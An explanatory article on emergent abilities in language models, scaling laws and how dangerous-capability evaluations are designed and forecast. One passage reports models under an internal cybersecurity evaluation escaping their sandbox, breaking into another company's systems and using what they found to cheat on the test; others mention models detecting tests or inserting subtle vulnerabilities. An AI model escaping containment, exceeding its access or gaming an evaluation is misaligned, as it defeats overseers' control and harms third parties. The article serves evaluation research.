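# Emergent capabilities and dangerous-capability evaluations: how scaling trends shape what evaluators test for

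## What are emergent capabilities, and what are dangerous-capability evaluations for?

An emergent capability is an ability that smaller AI models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores on that task. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that causes severe harm, such as attacking a power grid's computers, or could help a person do it. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on new models, and so do some governments. They have to choose the tests, and decide which results would worry them, before they know what the next model can do, so it matters how well they can forecast its abilities. Most forecasts start from the finding that models get better at predicting text at a steady, measurable rate as developers use more computing power to train them.

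### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Later training teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

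Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

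Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen before. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 3.0 if it was 5%. Researchers report the average over a large sample of text. Some prefer the exponential of this average, called perplexity, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

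Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law. When developers have enough data and divide their compute well between model size and training time, the fitted formula is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. For a model that starts at a loss of 3.0, the formula gives:

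| Compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 8.4 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it, and the loss falls by less each time. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

The formula cannot hold forever, since no model can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. A common later version adds a floor, L∞, which is the loss that no amount of compute removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, writes it as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where C is compute, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If the loss above the floor is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line. The slope differs from one training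 setup to another, so a scaling law is a fit to particular experiments and could stop working outside their range. Still, some of the 2020 trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which was enough for developers to train small models, extend the line, and estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it.

Better algorithms complicate comparisons between models of different years and make raw operation counts a poor guide to how strong a recent model is. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for such improvements, so that models made by different methods fit on one scale. If a new method reaches a given loss with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ operations with that method counts as 4 × 10²⁵ of the old kind. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that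 most of the Claude models the company released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and in many cases far fewer. He added that people tend to overestimate the figure.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

People care less about loss itself than about downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or finding a flaw in software, and performance on these tasks improves much less regularly than loss does. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this a paradox in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A large model's total loss is highly predictable, and lower loss goes with better average results across many tasks, but the specific abilities that come with it are hard to foresee.

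Their clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a model from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Among Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

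A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its performance on individual tasks jumps. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny share of all the text a model predicts. Suppose arithmetic makes up one token in 100,000, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to zero. Its average loss falls by 0.00003, too little to notice on a graph.

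There is no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy may have risen fairly gradually across that unmeasured range. Researchers also still dispute how much of the suddenness comes from how people score the tests. But a forecaster in 2020 who had only the arithmetic accuracy of the models under 6 billion parameters would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that, because people can type anything into a language model, an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. The problem gets worse with scale, since larger models tend to be harder to characterise. When the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Testers therefore have to worry about abilities that nobody looked for in the previous model, as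 well as new ones.

It is still hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. Jared Kaplan, known for the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also notes that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, so even a perfect forecast of it leaves out a stage that gives models much of their practical skill. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss keeps falling. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as saying that he does not know what they will be, and that "we may not be testing for them today".

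### What the tests measure

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, set out the case for testing. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's network if it or its user were trying to. Alignment evaluations test whether it would try this unprompted or go along with a user who asked.

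An obedient model can still be dangerous, because a malicious user can direct it to cause harm. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" therefore recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's wishes. Evidence that a model lacks a harmful capability is also very useful, because its propensities then matter much less. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition and persuasion, along with skills that would mainly help a model escape human oversight, such as recognising when it is being tested.

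CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill does not necessarily meet that definition. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well does not give anyone the centrifuges needed to do it.

Evaluators mostly use question sets, agent tasks and studies with human volunteers. Question sets are the cheapest. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, tests knowledge that could interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A computer can mark the answers, but a correct answer doesn't show that a model can apply the knowledge in practice.

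In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, usually inside an isolated computer system, and has to act over many steps. Cybersecurity evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that these exercises capture only limited aspects of real attacks.

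Human uplift studies come closest to testing what people fear, which is that a model could help someone do harm. Researchers give one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed at the same task. The results can overstate or understate the risk. A study that provides a laboratory and a clear goal removes obstacles a real attacker would face, while a small study can miss a real effect because of random variation. These studies are also so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

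Whatever the format, an evaluation's result depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) or repeated attempts. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step markedly improved its performance. Any test during those months would have underestimated what the model could do.

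### From threat model to decision

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes how an AI model's ability could lead to harm, including who acts and what they still need. For example, the threat might be a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus. Evaluators ask biologists and security experts where such a person would get stuck, and the experts might answer that the novice could not write a workable laboratory protocol. Evaluators cannot responsibly have volunteers produce a dangerous virus to test whether the AI model would help, so they choose a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in. Here it could be writing a protocol for recovering a virus, which experts can judge on paper.

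CSIS reports a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If, for example, 10 in 100 people would have succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds means that about 34 in 100 succeed with the model. That is a large improvement, but well short of 4.7 times as many people.

Developers turn evaluation results into decisions by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability, stated in advance, at which they call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using biological weapons. Going from 10 successes to 34 looks significant if written instructions are what holds novices back. But CSIS also reports a trial of hands-on laboratory work with 153 participants, in which AI had no significant effect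 on whether they completed a multi-stage task. If manual skill is the obstacle, a developer could reasonably conclude that its model is still some way below the threshold.

The two results are compatible because they measure different steps on the same path. The decision depends on which step the experts believe is the bottleneck. The laboratory result offers only limited reassurance, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

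### Why evaluators need forecasts

Running a test is fairly quick. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons that rely mostly on automated benchmarks take days, and closer examination of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Building a test can easily take months, because someone has to work through the threat model with experts, write tasks hard enough for a model that does not exist yet, and find out how well skilled humans do on them. Safeguards can take even longer, especially tighter security around a model's weights (the file of its parameters, which a thief could copy and run). A developer that waits for a finished model before starting this work will have to delay its release or release it with the work undone.

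Some harms could occur before a model is released. A thief could steal the weights during training, and a model that acts on its own could cause damage inside the company that made it. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers test models before their own engineers use them as coding assistants, in case a model slipped subtle vulnerabilities into code. Testing itself can also lead to harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

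Shevlane and colleagues propose that before a large training run, a developer test weaker models, including the previous generation and some small experimental ones, and try to forecast how the planned model will do on the same tests. The developer would then test the planned model at intervals during training. Concerning results would be grounds for delaying the run, pausing it or training a smaller model. The researchers list emergence among the limitations of their plan, because a capability that appears only at greater scale leaves little trace in the weaker models tested first. Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum described the science of capability prediction as "nascent". It reported that many developers guard against poor predictions by running a fuller assessment after a preset increase in performance or length of time, however far the model appears to be from the threshold.

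## Do capabilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers on both sides of this dispute accept that some test scores jump as models grow. They disagree about whether the models change abruptly or improve steadily in a way the scoring hides. If the improvement is steady, evaluators can measure it in weaker models before a stronger one becomes dangerous.

### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay near chance until models reach a critical scale, then rise well above chance. The paper lists dozens of cases from tests of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table gives the scale at which a few of these abilities appeared.

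| Ability | Model and parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
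| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On MMLU, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models that took about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing.

Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model worked examples with intermediate steps so that it writes out its own steps before answering. For LaMDA models trained with less than roughly 10²³ operations, this worked no better than asking for the answer directly. A technique that doesn't help a smaller model can therefore help a larger one, so testers can't rule it out based on results from last year's model.

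Scores that stay flat as models grow can badly mislead people about whether a larger model would do better, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example in the prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google later built PaLM, a much larger model with the same basic design, and it scored above chance.

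All these figures are historical. Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it. This soon happened when LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own claim, which is that scoring can hide gradual progress if a long answer counts only when every part is right. They took six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because many occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

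### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a full alternative explanation. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability that it gives to the right token, p, then rises smoothly too. If the answer has n tokens, the marker demands that all of them be right, and errors are independent of each other, then

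exact-match accuracy ≈ pⁿ

while the average number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens halves between the first two rows, which is clear progress. But researchers who count only exact matches see a model that can hardly do the task and then, a few models later, one that usually can.

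Small test sets make this worse. With a per-token accuracy of 0.70, a model gets about 0.08% of the answers entirely right. On a test of 100 questions, it will probably score zero and appear to lack the ability completely. On 10,000 questions, it would get about eight right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They had access to four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Performance on longer answers jumped with scale when they scored exact matches, but improved smoothly when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that would have to change to correct the answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact matches. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer,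 which the formula predicts.

They then examined a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that other researchers had compiled by hand. The jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. This answers the point about multiple-choice tasks, since a model can get steadily closer to preferring the right option while still scoring zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on such tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

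Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as size increased. When they counted only images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by requiring every character in a sequence to be right. Scoring alone can therefore produce a jump, but these tests don't show that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

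Some people found these results very reassuring. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described them under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The discussion in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* is more careful. It concludes only that the cases published so far were likely artefacts of the analysis, and does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

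In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticize the arithmetic results in particular. They point out that if the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, token edit distance counts one mistake, although the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to using edit distance to measure arithmetic, but it matters less for forecasting, because a crude score can still give useful warning if it improves before accuracy does.

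Their complaint about the graphs seems more serious to anyone worried about surprises. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the accuracy results from the larger test sets on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like part of a steady increase. Someone who relies on the model, or fears it, would still see a large change.

### Abilities that stay at chance until loss is low enough

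If scoring explained every jump, continuous measures should always show small models making progress. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks where continuous measures showed no such progress. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them roughly every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text. All the models used the same data and basic design.

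"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models' scores on twelve tests with their pretraining loss. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of 9), then rose. Model size made no visible difference among models with the same loss, so a small model that had trained for longer did as well as a larger one that reached that loss sooner.

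Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition also explains the earlier graphs of scores against size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters, N, much as it does with compute: L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is another constant. Although loss falls smoothly, an ability that needs a loss below some threshold η can appear only in models above a critical size of N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters.

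They checked the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed at chance level until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25% on every question. A model can improve that far by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning which answers are right. The same effect could explain part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

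This is good evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes, but it has limits. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the maths problems, where exact-match scoring could still be hiding progress. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text mixture and tokenizer, so other developers can't use it as a warning level. Scores also rose gradually after the threshold, so a developer who tested often during training would have had some time to notice. But a developer whose models were all still above the threshold would have had no rise in exam scores to extrapolate.

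### Luck between training runs

Developers usually train one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of very small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, 200 models at each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

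The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size. Anyone who trained a single network at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump there, though some seeds gave a smooth line.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which varies continuously, and the two groups remained. Learning the task did seem to require a minimum size, since successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

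Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU-style questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. A model three times as large reliably reached that level at 10%.

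The models near zero failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all, so learning the test format explains much of this split. This also weakens the case for a loss threshold on exams. Models with loss above the threshold may already have had some of the relevant knowledge, which a different kind of question might have revealed. A partly reset small model is also very different from a frontier model, and nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

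If the result does carry over, it changes what a developer can infer from a small trial model. Suppose models of that size have a 20% chance of acquiring some skill. A single trial model will lack the skill four times out of five, and its failure is weak evidence about a larger model whose chance might be 80%. A success would be much stronger evidence. Testing ten trial models with different seeds would help, but few developers would want to pay to train ten models close to full size.

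Some evidence suggests that seeds usually matter less than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports on ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models, and finds that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes but looked at individual skills, such as continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt. All ten models learned this skill at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between seeds.

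These findings can all be true if differences in particular skills mostly cancel out in broader measures. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this in their experiment, where the models' training loss formed a single smooth cluster but their loss on exam questions did not. Two models with nearly the same loss could therefore differ on the one skill that matters to an evaluator.

### What changes inside the network

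Baherwani and colleagues also looked for a cause. Language models have many attention heads, each with its own pattern of how much earlier tokens influence the next prediction. In a given training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring saved copies of the model. Probability is continuous, so pass-or-fail scoring doesn't explain the jump.

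They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one, which could not yet do the task. This recovered most of the difference between the two. The earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed, but it could not yet attend to the right parts of the input. In a simplified task where the correct pattern was known, pushing the model's attention towards that pattern made learning smooth and almost immediate.

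*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes other changes of this kind. The best-known is the formation of induction heads, which let a model recognize a repeating sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. When the researchers changed the design so that one-layer models could form induction heads, those models gained an ability they otherwise never developed.

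Most such jumps are too small to notice in the average loss. The survey adds that some skills appear more often than others in the training text, so the jumps happen at different times and together produce a steady decline in the loss.

An abrupt change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. In an effect known as grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. Researchers who examined the inner workings of networks that had learned modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times) found that the general method had been developing steadily while performance on new examples was still poor, so someone who knew what to look for could have predicted the improvement.

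Researchers learned what to look for by studying the finished network and then going back through copies saved during training. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

Berti and colleagues describe two further studies from 2025 that seem to disagree. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, and found sharp changes in how much the models learned from the biographies as they varied model size or the share of biographies in the mix. The changes appeared in loss as well as accuracy. Sun and Wang compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sudden jumps on any of them.

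But averages over thousands of models would look gradual even if each model acquired its skills abruptly, as long as the jumps happened at different sizes. The leaderboard study suggests that typical benchmark scores rarely jump across the whole field at once, but it is much weaker evidence about what one developer will find when it tests its next model for one skill.

### When every step has to succeed

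All-or-nothing scoring, such as exact match, may be the right way to measure some possible harms. Schaeffer and colleagues treat it as a distortion, and it often is one for tracking a model's general progress. But if an attacker needs to find a flaw, write working code to exploit it, get into a network and reach the right machine, a model that manages only three of the four steps has not broken in.

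The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If a task has t steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability pᵗ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) invert this formula to show that the longest task a model can complete with success rate s is approximately ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with about 50% success |
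|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 2 steps |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 steps |

At a success rate of 0.999 per step, the longest task would be about 690 steps, ten times as long as at 0.99. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point and might look close to saturated.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but real steps often don't. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption is false even for the tokens of a sum. Sinha and colleagues measured one way it fails by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns because its accuracy on each turn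 declined over time.

Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models did worse on later ones, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem and could also complete many more steps. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps at a time, while DeepSeek-V3, without such reasoning, could not manage four. So a change in how a model reasons can greatly increase the number of steps it can complete, with no comparable change in scale.

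Other departures from independence make a model more dangerous than you would expect from the table. The model may notice a failed step and try again. If it gets three attempts at each step and can tell when one has worked, a success rate of 0.70 per attempt becomes 0.97 per step, and it completes all ten steps 76% of the time instead of 3%. Steps may also depend on the same skill. In the extreme case, the model gets every step right whenever it understands the problem, so if it understands the problem 70% of the time, it completes the whole task 70% of the time.

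The danger also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. A 3% chance of success is poor for an attacker who will be caught after one attempt, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts without being noticed has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For some harms, then, a model becomes dangerous long before it is reliable, and an evaluator who waits for a high score on the full task will notice the danger too late.

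Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that many sudden changes have more gradual changes underneath them, but this helps only an evaluator who chose the right thing to measure beforehand. That choice is easy for arithmetic, because every sum has a known answer and anyone can count the correct digits. It is harder for a cyberattack, because the evaluator has to work out the steps in advance and test each one, and the model may take a route that avoids the step everyone expected to stop it.

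Even with the right measurement, forecasts may be imprecise. Wei and colleagues saw loss improve on their six tasks while scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. Small errors in the predicted success rate per step also compound over a long task. If an evaluator expects the next model to succeed on 92% of steps, give or take three percentage points, its success rate on a ten-step task could be from 31% to 60%. Better methods for predicting task scores can narrow that range, but only for tasks that someone has thought to include in the evaluation.

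## How well can a model's abilities be predicted from smaller models?

Forecasters usually predict a larger model's task score from its training compute in two steps. First they fit a scaling law to small models and use it to predict the larger model's loss. Then they fit a curve relating the small models' task scores to their losses and read off the score at the predicted loss. The first step works well, so most of the uncertainty comes from the second.

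Loss is a useful intermediate step in predicting scores because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, as Du and colleagues found. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that early attempts to predict scores directly from compute or model size often showed noisy relationships.

### From loss to score

Exam scores start near chance and cannot go above 100%, so the second curve is usually S-shaped. One common form is

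score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^((L − m)/w))

where L is the loss, g is the score from guessing, m is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and w sets how gradual the rise is. The table shows an invented four-option exam with m = 2.0 and w = 0.05, for models whose loss follows the 2020 scaling law.

| Compute | Loss | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.4 | 25.0% |
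| 2.3× | 2.3 | 25.2% |
| 5.7× | 2.2 | 26.3% |
| 14× | 2.1 | 33.9% |
| 38× | 2.0 | 62.5% |
| 107× | 1.9 | 91.1% |

Suppose a developer has trained the first three models and tested each on 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves such a score by about 1.4 percentage points, so all three results are consistent with guessing. They fit a curve with its midpoint at a loss of 2.0, but also one with its midpoint at 1.5. To reach the midpoint, the developer would need about seven times the third model's compute on the first curve and about 2,000 times as much on the second.

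Testing the fourth model would help a lot, because 34% is clearly above chance. Even then, the second step magnifies any error from the first. Near the midpoint, the score rises by almost four points for every 0.01 that the loss falls, so a 1% error in the loss changes the forecast by seven or eight points. The developer also has to estimate the midpoint and the steepness from a single informative result.

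### Counting rare successes

Evaluators can improve the forecast by looking for successes that are too rare for an ordinary test to register. The best-known example is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI recorded the HumanEval forecast before training finished.

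For a given set of problems, the formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^−k

where C is compute and α and k are constants. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Because the formula uses its logarithm, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as a rise from 1% to 10%, and a small model that nearly always fails can still inform the forecast.

OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. These results are impressive, but OpenAI's choice of problems made forecasting easier. It left out the 15 hardest and fitted its curve only where every model had solved every problem at least once. This excluded problems that small models never solve, which would matter most to someone worried about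 a new ability.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. One example was performance on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds and ignore how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI did not disclose its full method. Hu, Liu and colleagues published a method that others could check in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They have a model attempt each problem until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times, and estimate its success rate from the number of attempts. Like a larger test set, this can detect success rates so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero.

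They derived the expected curve from the ordinary scaling law. Suppose the model's loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of its size, N. Multiplying the token probabilities together then gives

success rate = exp(−c·N^−α)

where c and α are constants. A graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text. They predicted the largest model's results from the smaller models' results, first with one curve for the whole test and then with a separate curve for each problem.

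| Test | Training data | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Separate curves usually do better because a model can be nearly perfect on easy problems while still almost always failing the hard ones. The paper highlights the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true rate, but the error in the last row was 19%. Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a string of emoji represents, had looked emergent under ordinary scoring, so measuring any trend on it is still remarkable.

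However, these forecasts covered a fairly small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and was trained on proportionally more text, so its training took about 2.6 times as much compute.

Some abilities also improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, progress sped up as the models grew, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated how well the larger ones did. The researchers fitted a curve to these results afterwards but did not predict them.

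Hu and colleagues proved that requiring a model to get several steps right can't produce this acceleration if success on each step follows the formula. The whole task then improves at the formula's pace or more slowly, because the step that improves most slowly limits it. They suggest that a model contains two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. A curve based on this idea fits the data better, but that isn't strong evidence, because the curve has four adjustable numbers where the ordinary formula has two, and the researchers call their test of the idea superficial.

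Repeated sampling needs tasks where guessing almost never works and a computer can easily check the answers. It could suit some cybersecurity tasks, since a program can check whether an exploit works. It would be much harder to use for laboratory protocols, because an expert would have to read each one. On multiple-choice exams, lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

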